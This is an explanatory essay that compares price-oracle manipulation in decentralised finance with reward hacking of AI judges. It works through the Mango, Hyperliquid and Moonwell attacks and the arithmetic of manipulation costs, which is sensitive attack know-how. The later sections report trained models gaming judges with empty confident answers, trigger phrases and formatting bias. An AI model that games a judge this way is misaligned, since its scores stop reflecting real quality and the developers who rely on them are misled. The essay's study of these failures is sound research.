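# Price-oracle manipulation in decentralised finance as a precedent for gaming AI judges

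## What are price oracles and AI judges, and why compare them?

A price oracle supplies the market price of an asset to a blockchain program. The program uses that price to lend money, close loans or settle bets, and no person reviews the result first. An AI judge is a learned model that grades the output of another AI model. Developers use its grades to train or evaluate that other model. In both cases, an automatic system acts on a reported value that stands in for something the system cannot observe. People have taken large sums from blockchain programs by distorting prices, and models in training have learned to raise a judge's score without doing the task better.

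### Smart contracts and oracles

A blockchain is a ledger of which thousands of computers, called nodes, each keep an identical copy. A smart contract is a program stored on that ledger that moves money when its conditions are met, without anyone having to approve the transfer. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, uses these programs to provide lending, trading and other financial services.

A smart contract cannot look up a price because every node must run the same code and get the same result, according to *Oracles*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website. If a contract fetched a token's dollar price from a website, the nodes would query the site at slightly different moments, get different answers, and no longer agree on who owns what. So contracts read only what is already on the ledger.

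An oracle puts the price on the blockchain. Typically, a program outside the blockchain collects prices from exchanges and sends the result in as a transaction. A contract on the blockchain stores the number, and other contracts read it. Every node then uses the same figure, whether or not it is correct.

*The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, gives the example of two developers who set up a contract that pays one of them if the temperature in a certain city falls below 10°C. That developer could bribe the oracle to report a colder day. If the contract pays out daily for a year on that one reading, it will keep paying after everyone knows the reading was false, because nobody can change the data once the blockchain has validated it.

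Some oracles report the latest price, while others report a time-weighted average price (TWAP) over a set window, so that a brief distortion has little effect. An optimistic oracle can answer questions such as who won an election. It accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it within a set time. The proposer and the disputer each put down a deposit, called a bond, and whoever is found wrong loses theirs.

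### One loan, from deposit to liquidation

A lending protocol is a program on a blockchain that lends assets against deposited collateral, which it values at the oracle's price. Two of the main ones, Aave and Compound, held about $25 billion and $3 billion in June 2025, according to *A Theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2025). These protocols cannot pursue a borrower who doesn't repay, so lenders can rely only on the collateral.

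Take a borrower who deposits 10 tokens while the oracle reports a price of $15. The protocol multiplies the amount by the price, a formula that the documentation of Morpho, another lending protocol, spells out, and records collateral worth $150. The borrower takes out $100. From then on the protocol tracks the loan by a ratio, which Aave's *Health Factor* page defines as follows:

health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

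The protocol's governing body sets the threshold as a percentage for each kind of collateral. At 80%, a $100 loan backed by $150 of collateral starts with a health factor of 150 × 0.8 ÷ 100 = 1.2. In Bartoletti and Lipparini's model, the borrower may borrow more or withdraw collateral only if the health factor stays at 1 or above, so $150 of collateral supports at most $120 of debt.

Suppose the token's price then falls. The health factor drops below 1 once the collateral is worth less than $125, or $12.50 a token. At $11 a token, the health factor is 0.88 and the loan is open to liquidation, the forced closing of a loan or position whose collateral no longer covers it with the required margin. Anyone may repay the debt and take collateral of equal value plus a bonus. With a 10% bonus, the liquidator pays $100 and receives $110 worth of tokens, which is all ten. The borrower keeps the borrowed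 $100 but loses the deposit. The bonus is meant to get other people to close weak loans before the collateral is worth less than the debt. Aave describes fierce competition for the bonuses, mostly between automated programs.

The oracle's price therefore settles how much the borrower can take out, whether collateral can leave, when liquidation begins and how many tokens the liquidator gets. Suppose that the market price stayed at $15 throughout and only the report was wrong:

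| Reported price | Recorded collateral | Health factor of the $100 loan | What the protocol permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 (correct) | $150 | 1.2 | Total borrowing of up to $120 |
| $11 (too low) | $110 | 0.88 | A liquidator pays $100 for tokens worth $150 |
| $30 (too high) | $300 | 2.4 | Total borrowing of up to $240 against tokens worth $150 |

The low report moves $50 from the borrower to the liquidator. The high report leaves the lenders $90 short if a borrower takes the full $240 and never repays. Bartoletti and Lipparini prove general versions of both results for an adversary with enough capital to move prices. They also prove that, in their model, only a price update can change the combined net worth of all users. Deposits and loans don't change any user's net worth, and a liquidation only moves value from the borrower to the liquidator. Their basic rules let only a special user,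 the oracle, update prices, so problems arise when someone else finds a way to cause an update.

### One perpetual position

A perpetual exchange is a venue for futures contracts with no expiry date. An ordinary futures contract is a bet on a price. It settles on a fixed day, which ties the contract's price to the market. A perpetual never settles, so the venue instead uses funding, a regular payment between traders who have bet on a rise (longs) and traders who have bet on a fall (shorts). The glossary in *A Unified Framework and Comparative Study of Decentralized Finance Derivatives Protocols* (2025) explains that longs pay shorts when the contract trades above an index of prices from several exchanges. When it trades below the index, shorts pay longs. The venue also uses a mark price for margin and liquidation, which *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes as the venue's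 internal estimate of a fair price.

Suppose a trader on Hyperliquid, a large perpetual futures exchange, goes long 10 tokens at $15 with fivefold leverage. The position is worth $150, and Hyperliquid's *Contract specifications* require the trader to put up one fifth of that, $30. The trader's equity rises or falls by $10 for each dollar the mark price moves, so at $18 it has doubled to $60. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* page sets a minimum equity, called the maintenance margin, which is 10% of the position for an asset with a maximum leverage of five. The trader's equity reaches that minimum at a mark price of about $13.33, 11% below the entry price. Below that, the exchange starts closing the position, and a rebound a minute later does not reopen it.

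According to Hyperliquid's *Robust price indices*, funding, profit and liquidation on Hyperliquid all depend on reference prices that change about every three seconds. Some of these prices rely more on outside markets than others. For two of its contracts, Hyperliquid names its own spot market (where people trade the token itself) as the most liquid source.

A wrong price can originate in the market or in the oracle. Chainlink, which sells oracle services, illustrates this in *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* with an asset that would normally trade at $100. If a manipulator pushes the market to $200, a properly working oracle reports $200. If the market stays at $100 and the oracle reports $70, the oracle has failed. The survey *SoK* (2021) makes the same distinction. The distinction matters a good deal when designing a defence, but the lending protocol receives only a price and responds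 to both errors in the same way.

### Training on a judge's score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a task and produces an answer, which is then scored. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

A fixed program can often score a sum or a piece of code. No such program exists for a legal summary or advice, and people cannot read millions of answers, so developers use an AI judge. This may be a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences between answers to output a single number, or a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the prompted kind broadly, allowing its output to be a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale.

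The judge's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the designers want but cannot measure directly at scale. Training works as intended while the two rise together. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) reports a mild case. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge, the policy drifted towards headers, bullet points and longer answers. On one question-answering test, 59% of its responses had headers of a certain kind, compared with at most 22% in any other run. The formatting did not change the factual content of the answers.

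The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) objects to the word "hacking". It argues that the policy is maximising the function its developers supplied, and that the fault lies in the function. Training then makes the problem worse by reinforcing whatever scored well. This seems right, and it means that a policy can reward hack without intending to cheat or representing the judge internally.

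The harm a flawed judge does depends on how its scores are used. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of answers that are confident, well laid out and wrong, which makes 30% its false-positive rate for such answers. If a model produces them 2% of the time, its exposure (how often it produces them, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for them) is 0.6%. If the judge is only used to grade or rank finished models, it will overrate this one slightly but will not change how the model answers. If its scores are used as a training reward, they will. On questions the model cannot answer, bluffing has a 30% chance of being rewarded, while admitting ignorance might earn nothing, so training makes bluffing more common. If bluffs come to make up half of all answers, exposure reaches 15%, even though the judge's false-positive rate is still 30%.

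Grading easily turns into optimisation, though. Developers who try many versions of a system and keep the top scorer are optimising for the score, even if they train nothing. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automated loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for every rating. Human ratings happened to average nearer to 3 than the judge's usual fours and fives did, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop promoted the empty rubric. The loop gamed the error measure rather than a judge's verdict, but it did so by selection alone.

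### The common structure, and where the comparison came from

The true value is *v* and the reported value is *r*. The automatic system acts on *r* alone. Whoever profits from a higher *r* can increase it by raising *v*, which may be slow and difficult, or by widening the gap between *r* and *v*. In the loan, *v* is what the collateral would sell for, and the gain is money. In training, *v* is the true reward, and the "gain" is only that the algorithm makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The losers are the lenders in the first case and the people who rely on the finished model in the second.

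DeFi is a useful precedent because its oracles have operated under attack for years. *From Means to Medians* (2025) attributes the attacks to large contract values, automated execution and weak legal enforcement, which together make manipulation profitable and hard to deter. Duley and colleagues cite a count of 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, with losses of $403.2 million. Designers have had to build defences against attackers with money at stake, and the results are public.

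The idea that the two fields share a problem goes back at least to July 2016, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published the essay *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. Cryptoeconomics is the design of incentives for people who use and run blockchains, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, here mainly from advanced AI. Buterin argued that both fields try to regulate a clever and unpredictable system with "a very simple and dumb system whose properties once created are inflexible". His AI example was a machine told to cure cancer that kills everyone, which satisfies the instruction as written. His blockchain example was The DAO, a fund run by smart contracts, whose code allowed something its developers had not intended. He granted that the gap in ability differs between the fields. In AI safety, agents with an IQ of 150 try to control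 agents with an IQ of 6,000, while in cryptoeconomics, agents with an IQ of 5 try to control agents with an IQ of 150.

Buterin also thought that remedies from one field could work in the other. He pointed to rules that force a delay before any action takes effect, mathematical proofs that a program can never do certain things, and separate teams building the same component so that one team's mistake doesn't affect every version. However, the essay doesn't discuss price feeds, and its AI examples concern goals that people write down. His description fits a modern AI judge less well than it fits a lending contract, because the judge is itself a large model and developers can retrain it. Buterin returned to AI judges in 2024, with an argument about whether they should be open or closed.

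Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of price oracles and reward judges. Searches of preprints and the wider web found only related work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* comes closest, with appeals, random audits and a hierarchy of verifiers, but it takes the legal system as its model. Wahi does use the word "oracle", but to mean an authority whose answer is final, and wants developers to treat the judge as an adviser instead.

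## How does moving an oracle's price yield money?

In the earlier loan example, a report of $30 for a $15 token let a borrower gain $90 by never repaying. That sum leaves out what it costs to make the oracle report $30. If the oracle reads the market faithfully, someone has to push the market itself to $30, and that means buying a lot of tokens for more than they are worth. (Attackers at Bonzo Lend and Ostium forged the price report instead.) Manipulation pays when the value taken at the false price exceeds the cost of creating it:

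profit = (assets taken − true value of the collateral abandoned) − cost of moving the price

An attacker can take more money the further they distort the price and the more collateral the protocol accepts, up to the amount lenders have deposited. The cost of the attack depends on how much buying the market can absorb before the price moves. The two amounts are largely unrelated, and a protocol is at risk when it accepts millions of dollars' worth of a token whose price an attacker could double by spending a few hundred thousand.

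### Why thin markets are cheap to move

Many small tokens trade mainly in automated pools on a blockchain. A pool holds two tokens, and anyone may swap one for the other as long as the product of the two balances stays the same (fees aside). This rule determines how much it costs to move a price.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 2,000,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The quoted price is the ratio of the balances, 2,000 USDC per ETH, and their product is 2 billion. If a trader pays in another 2,000,000 USDC, the USDC balance rises to 4,000,000. The ETH balance has to fall to 500 to keep the product at 2 billion, so the trader receives the other 500 ETH. The quoted price is now 4,000,000 ÷ 500 = 8,000 USDC per ETH, four times the original. In general, multiplying the price by *m* takes a payment of (√*m* − 1) times the pool's initial USDC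 balance.

The manipulation costs less than the 2,000,000 USDC paid, because the trader now owns 500 ETH. If the trader sells them back before anyone else trades, the pool returns the 2,000,000 USDC less fees. With a 0.3% fee on each trade, left in the pool, the round trip costs about $6,000. If other traders act first, they sell their own ETH into the pool at the inflated price until the price falls back to 2,000. The trader then holds 500 ETH that cost $2,000,000 and are worth $1,000,000.

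| Price multiplied by | Payment into the pool | Loss if others restore the price first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $236,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 | $828,000 | $243,000 |
| 4 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 9 | $4,000,000 | $2,667,000 |

All of these sums are proportional to the size of the pool. In a pool of 10 ETH and 20,000 USDC, an attacker needs $20,000 to quadruple the price and loses at most $10,000.

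A manipulator can profit even after bearing the full loss. Suppose that a lending protocol takes its ETH price from the larger pool alone and lends 80% of the reported value. The manipulator deposits the 500 ETH, which the protocol values at $4,000,000, borrows $3,200,000 and never repays it. Having spent $2,000,000 on the ETH, the manipulator makes a profit of $1,200,000. The lenders are left with collateral worth $1,000,000, so they lose $2,200,000. The other $1,000,000 of their loss went to the traders who sold ETH into the pool at the inflated price, and who may not have known about the attack.

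### What flash loans changed

The attacker still needs the $2,000,000, which a flash loan can supply without collateral, on condition that the borrower repays it within the same blockchain transaction. Flash loans are a legitimate service, as Chowdhary (2026) notes in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*. One transaction can bundle many steps, and the blockchain either carries out all of them or cancels all of them. If the borrower cannot repay at the end, the loan itself is cancelled. The lender therefore runs no credit risk and can lend very large sums to strangers.

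This meant that manipulators no longer needed to be rich, and that a failed attempt cost them only the transaction fee. It also affects the last column of the table, because nobody else can trade between the steps of a single transaction. The manipulator can push the price, use it and sell back before other traders can correct it, which cuts the cost of quadrupling the price in the larger pool from as much as $1,000,000 to about $6,000.

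All this depends on the protocol acting on a price from within the same transaction. An oracle that averages prices over time, or collects them from exchanges outside the blockchain, prevents this. Manipulators can still use a slower attack, spending real money to keep a market price wrong for minutes, as they did at Mango Markets, Hyperliquid and Moonwell.

### How large a distortion has to be

Bartoletti and Lipparini work out when over-borrowing is profitable. In their version, the attacker pushes down the price of the token to be borrowed and leaves the collateral's price alone. Suppose the token is worth $10, and the attacker deposits $150 of collateral at a liquidation threshold of 80%. At the correct price, the attacker can borrow 12 tokens, worth $120. If the oracle reports $7.50, the same deposit supports 16 tokens. Once the price recovers, those tokens are worth $160, so the attacker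 does better to keep them and abandon the $150 of collateral.

They prove that default is profitable if and only if the reported price falls by more than 1 minus the liquidation threshold, which here is 20%. At a reported price of exactly $8, the attacker gets 15 tokens worth $150 and gains nothing. By the same algebra, an attacker who overstates the price of collateral must raise it to more than 1 ÷ threshold times its true value. The price has to rise by more than a quarter at a threshold of 80%, and more than double at 50%. A manipulator therefore has to overcome the same margin that protects lenders from ordinary price swings.

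The attacker's gain in this theorem is formally zero, because taking a loan leaves net worth unchanged in the model. The attacker profits by not repaying the loan. Bartoletti and Lipparini capture this profit with a separate measure, the user's credits in the pool minus the user's debts to it. When that number is negative, the protocol holds less than the user owes.

The companion theorem covers forced liquidation. The attacker pushes the price of someone else's collateral close to zero, liquidates the loan and lets the price recover, and this time the attacker's net worth rises.

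Neither theorem includes a cost for moving the price, and the model leaves out flash loans. Combined with the pool arithmetic, the result is discouraging for anyone who accepts thinly traded collateral. Raising the price by 25% in the larger pool requires $236,000, of which the manipulator loses at most $25,000. In the pool a hundredth of that size, the manipulator loses at most $250.

An attacker can sometimes profit without moving the price. During a market crash on 10 October 2025, the same tokens traded at very different prices on different exchanges. *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves*, Fechuky's proposal to the token holders of the lending protocol Moonwell, describes how an attacker took flash loans, deposited the money as collateral and borrowed three tokens that Moonwell's oracles were undervaluing. The attacker then sold the tokens where prices were higher. This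 closely matches the over-borrowing theorem, except that the crash caused the mispricing, not the attacker. The attack left about $1.7 million of bad debt, meaning loans that nobody will repay and no collateral covers.

### Mango Markets, October 2022

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. It had its own token, MNGO, and offered a perpetual contract on it. The platform's oracle followed MNGO's price on outside exchanges. Users could borrow against their positions, including profits they had not yet cashed in.

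In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts on Mango Markets, one long on the MNGO perpetual and the other short by the same amount. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, he then bought large quantities of MNGO on three other platforms. The price rose until the long position had a large paper profit, and he borrowed against it. When he sold the MNGO, the price collapsed, the short position became profitable, and he borrowed against that too.

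A trader can profit from betting against himself if he can borrow against the winning side and leave most of the losing side's debt unpaid. Suppose the two accounts take opposite sides of a bet on 10 tokens at $15, each with $30 of collateral, and the price goes to $45. The long account gains $300 and the short account loses $300, so together they have made nothing. But the short account can lose only the $30 it holds, while the platform accepts the long account's $300 gain as collateral and lends real assets against it. When the borrower leaves without repaying, the other users bear the loss.

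Eisenberg took more than $100 million, which WilmerHale describe as effectively all the assets on the platform. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) puts the figure at $110 million, and the Canadian law firm McMillan at over $116 million.

Fortune's *Mango Markets trading platform on Solana seemingly hit by exploit* (2022) reports that Mango and OtterSec, a security firm, both said the oracles had not failed, but had reported a price that people had moved on the exchanges. If they were right, a more accurate oracle would not have protected Mango, because its mistake was to lend against paper profits in a token whose market one person could move.

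The attacker offered to return tokens if Mango's token holders, who governed the platform by vote, agreed to waive any criminal investigation, pay a bounty and forgive the bad debt. Fortune reported that the vote stood at 99% in favour the next morning. McMillan valued the tokens that Eisenberg offered to return at $46 million. A later settlement recovered about $67 million.

### The Eisenberg rulings

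Four days after the trades, Eisenberg announced on Twitter that they were his and called them "legal open market actions". In January 2023 the US Justice Department charged him with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, and in April 2024 a New York jury convicted him on all three counts. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud.

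The commodities counts failed on venue, the rule that prosecutors must bring a case where an essential part of the crime took place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* describes the government's two claimed connections to New York. Manhattan staff at a vendor for AscendEX, one of the exchanges where Eisenberg had bought MNGO, had helped identify the manipulation. A Mango user in Poughkeepsie, New York, had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. The judge held that neither event was part of the conduct that made up the offence.

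As WilmerHale point out, the court found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price to obtain the loans. It held only that the government had tried him for it in the wrong place.

The wire fraud charge required a false statement that mattered to the victim's decision. Prosecutors argued that anyone who borrows against collateral implies that the collateral is genuine. The judge found no such implication because the platform had no rule against manipulation, no formal duty to repay and no requirement to keep enough collateral. The software would lend to any account whose numbers qualified, so nothing Eisenberg might have implied could have influenced it.

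The ruling does not go as far as endorsing the common industry argument that whatever the code permits is allowed. WilmerHale notes that the court judged the purchases on the other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, and gave no weight to Mango's design in assessing them. The court did not decide whether prosecutors could win a conviction for that trading in a district with proper venue. Bloomberg Law reported at the time that the Justice Department still had to choose whether to pursue the two vacated charges.

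Platforms could also respond to the wire fraud ruling by writing the missing rules. Written terms would not stop the software from lending, but they would give a borrower something to misrepresent. In a related case on 16 November 2026, another Manhattan judge acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of stealing $25 million from other traders by exploiting a software bug, again because prosecutors had not shown a material misrepresentation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

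### Hyperliquid's JELLY market, March 2025

The manipulator at Mango borrowed against the winning side of a pair of bets, while a trader at Hyperliquid tried to make the exchange take on the losing side.

JELLY was a small token worth about one cent. On 26 March 2025 the trader opened a short position of about $4 million in Hyperliquid's JELLY perpetual, and long positions of similar total size in other accounts. The trader then withdrew margin from the short account, which pushed it into liquidation. The position was too big to close in the market. Hyperliquid's trading vault, a fund in which ordinary users deposit money for a share of the profits, takes over such positions, so it was now short about 400 million tokens.

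Heavy buying on spot markets outside Hyperliquid then drove JELLY's price up more than fourfold, and Hyperliquid's reference price followed. Each one-cent rise added about $4 million to the vault's loss and the same amount to the long side's gains. The vault's unrealised loss passed $10 million.

Hyperliquid's validators, the operators who confirm transactions on its blockchain, voted to remove the JELLY market before anyone could collect. They closed all positions at $0.0095, close to the short's opening price and far below the market price. The vault ended with a profit of about $700,000. Hyperliquid promised to compensate other traders who had held long positions, except for accounts it had flagged.

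The exchange then limited how much of the vault's money could go into liquidated positions, tied the maximum size of each market to the token's total value, and began using the blockchain for votes on whether to remove a market. These changes could make manipulation unprofitable by reducing the earnings from a false price, though they did not make the reference price more accurate.

The validators succeeded partly because a gain on an open perpetual position is only an entry in the exchange's books, and whoever controls the books can recalculate it. Mango, by contrast, had already handed over the assets. Critics objected that a small group had replaced a market price with one that saved the exchange's own fund. It is hard to see what would stop the same group from doing this when the market price was genuine.

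### Moonwell, August 2026

Moonwell is a lending protocol that runs mainly on Base, a blockchain built by the exchange Coinbase. The tokens it accepted as collateral included MAMO, which belongs to a personal finance app. The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base* reports that before the attack, all MAMO together was worth about $6 million, and about $1.2 million of it was traded per day, mostly in two pools.

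The fullest account of the attack is Anmol's *Moonwell $8.7M mMAMO Exchange Rate Inflation Exploit (Explained)* (2026), written for a security firm that sells audits. Moonwell's oracle took its MAMO price from the same thin pools in which the attacker was buying. On 27 August, the price Moonwell accepted rose 38-fold, from about 1.06 cents to a peak of 40.2 cents. Moonwell lent 50% of MAMO's reported value, so default would have become worthwhile once the price had slightly more than doubled.

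The attacker also exploited a gap in Moonwell's accounting. Depositors receive shares in a pool, and each share stands for a fraction of the pool's tokens. Moonwell had capped MAMO deposits at 20 million tokens, but the cap covered only tokens that came in through the deposit function. The attacker deposited about 15 million that way and sent another 53 million straight to the contract. This transfer created no new shares, so each existing share now stood for 3.68 times as many tokens. The attacker held about three quarters of the shares.

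Before any of this, the deposit was worth $159,904. Multiplying by both distortions gives the value Moonwell recorded at the peak:

$159,904 × 3.68 × 38 ≈ $22 million

Half of that was available to borrow, and the attacker took out $11.0 million in bitcoin-backed tokens, ETH and dollars over 18 loans.

Anmol estimates that the attacker bought about $7.5 million of MAMO. Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, gives $7 million, and an estimated loss of $3.8 million on those purchases after the attacker sold what could be sold. On those figures, the attack made a profit of roughly $7 million overall. The figures are estimates from public transaction records, but they would have to be badly wrong for the attacker to have lost money. The $8.7 million in most headlines is the amount the attacker moved to another blockchain, which includes both borrowed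 assets and proceeds from selling MAMO.

Liquidation did not protect the lenders. Anmol counts 595 liquidations, which took nearly all of the attacker's collateral, but by then the attacker was already moving the borrowed assets out.

A working cap of 20 million MAMO would have limited the attacker's loans to about $4 million, or 50% of the tokens' value at the peak price. That is close to the estimated trading loss. The attack might still have made money, since the attacker would not have needed to buy 53 million tokens to give away, but any profit would have been small. Anmol recommends counting every token in the contract towards the cap, however it arrived. He also recommends not lending against a token until its price comes from a time-weighted average or a second source, or its market passes a minimum size.

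Moonwell first responded by stopping lending. About two hours after the borrowing began, it announced that it had cut the borrowing limit on all its main Base markets to one wei, the smallest unit of a token. This prevented further losses but did not address the existing ones. Basis Desk's *Moonwell cbBTC Suppliers Request Bad-Debt Remediation Plan* (2026), a machine-written summary of threads on Moonwell's forum, reports that two months later one of the bitcoin markets had $4.29 million in bad debt. In late September, cash and healthy loans covered only about 22% of what that market owed depositors. Two rounds of governance proposals had changed how interest built up on the bad loans but had not offered a compensation plan. When a borrower did repay something, automated scripts withdrew the money before people could. On 3 November, a depositor petitioned for a queue that would share out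 repayments proportionally.

Harrison counts this as Moonwell's fourth pricing incident in less than a year, and the others show that the protocol could lose money without anyone attacking a market. In November 2025 a faulty oracle for another token led to $3.7 million of bad debt. In February 2026 a configuration error made the oracle price a token at $1.12 instead of about $2,200, and liquidators seized 1,096 of these tokens from borrowers whose loans had been sound. The Defiant reports that contributors noticed within four minutes and cut the limits, but that correcting the oracle took a five-day vote and waiting period.

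### From false prices to flawed logic

The gap in Moonwell's deposit cap was a flaw in the protocol's logic, and such flaws have come to cause a larger share of the losses from flash-loan attacks. In October 2026 Chowdhary reported on a study in the *Journal of Financial Crime* by Tim Hall of the University of Winchester and Remo Stieger, formerly of SyntiFi Risk Intelligence. Hall and Stieger found 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion, and divided them into attacks that distort a price feed and attacks that exploit a protocol's logic. Logic flaws accounted for 28% of the losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that.

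Protocols may have stopped reading prices that a single transaction could move, leading attackers to look elsewhere. The percentages fit this explanation, but they are weaker evidence for it than they look because a few attacks dominate the total. The largest took $197 million and a governance attack took $181 million, together nearly a third of all the losses in the study. One more or one fewer attack of that size in either period would shift the shares considerably.

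The study also covers only attacks that used flash loans, so it doesn't show how often people manipulate prices with their own money, as Eisenberg did. Its data end two years before the attack on Moonwell. That attack would be hard to place in either group, because the flaw in the cap multiplied the attacker's collateral by less than four and the rise in MAMO's price multiplied it by 38.

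## How does a trained model learn to exploit an AI judge?

A model can learn to exploit an AI judge without planning to, as long as there is some randomness in its answers and the judge sometimes accepts a bad one. Eisenberg and the Moonwell attacker, by contrast, planned which price to move and what to do afterwards.

### From one accepted answer to a habit

Most of the experiments below use a training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and the judge gives each one a reward. In the simplest case the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group:

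advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem it cannot solve. Seven are honest attempts that arrive at a wrong number, and the judge rejects them. The eighth contains no mathematics and just confidently states that the answer is correct, and the judge accepts it. The group's average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the empty claim gets an advantage of about 2.5 while each honest attempt gets about −0.35. A single training step changes the policy very little, but the same claim fits every problem, so the policy can repeat it on the next one and the judge may accept it again.

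The exploit can spread until the policy produces little else. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. In one, the judge tended to accept a phrase that normally opens a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became such a phrase with no reasoning after it. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Once the judge accepts every answer in a group, each reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing more about solving the problem.

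### Noise and bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

The bias in the judge's score depends on features of the answer other than its quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise, while the noise is random. In this model, reward hacking occurs when the average bias in the scores of the policy's answers rises during training while the average true reward stays level or falls. This definition excludes the milder case where both rise and the score overstates the improvement.

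A judge's random errors do less harm than its systematic ones because the model cannot learn to trigger them. A wrong answer accepted by chance is no more likely to be accepted next time. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, at random. Correct answers then earn a reward 70% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, a difference of 40 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect judge. Learning is slower, but it still favours correct answers as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

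*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a test of this on programming tasks, with both error rates varied. The best average score on the unit tests was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, which makes the verdict random. The judge with 30% error rates therefore kept about four fifths of the improvement that the 5% judge achieved over the random one. Most settings had only one run, so small differences are unreliable. Some models tolerate less noise. Gupta and Joshi cite one that collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions.

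In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and patterned errors in a checker's verdicts. They trained policies on long sums, which can be checked exactly, and added known kinds of error to the verdicts. Random errors delayed learning. So did rejecting correct answers written in a certain format, because the policy learned to avoid the format. Accepting every answer that contained a chosen word was worse, and how much worse depended on the word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy solved 85.6% of the problems after training with a correct checker, 64.3% when a polite opening word guaranteed acceptance, and 0.6% when a programming term did.

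The polite word left the rest of the answer intact. The programming term led the policy to write code and invent its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that got the sums wrong. How often a word appeared at the start of training, multiplied by the advantage it brought, was a better predictor than the checker's initial error rate, which did not predict any of this.

### A rising proxy and a falling true score

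Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how far a policy can be optimised against a learned judge before its answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward instead. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with both the proxies and the larger model.

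The proxy score kept climbing, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. For the simplest method, which writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve was:

true score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the policy's answers have moved from where they started (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β is how fast that gain fades. The true score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results at *n* = 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similarly shaped curve, with β log *d* in place of β*d*.

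Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike any the reward model had trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping. In Wang's terms, this is a bias that grows as the policy moves away from familiar answers. Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, selecting for a high proxy score picks partly for quality and partly for luck. Each extra point of proxy still brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward does not fall.

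More training data for the judge helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that is roughly proportional to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of human comparisons behind the judge and *K* is the divergence (*d*²) that the developers allow. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, developers cannot rely on further optimisation to bring any gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which doubles the useful divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, fit the formula closely.

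The same curve appears with prompted judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded every answer against a list of criteria, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. Claude costs about 20 times as much, which is why developers train against the cheaper judge. Scores from both judges rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers reached 72%. Claude's grades aren't the true reward either, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose.

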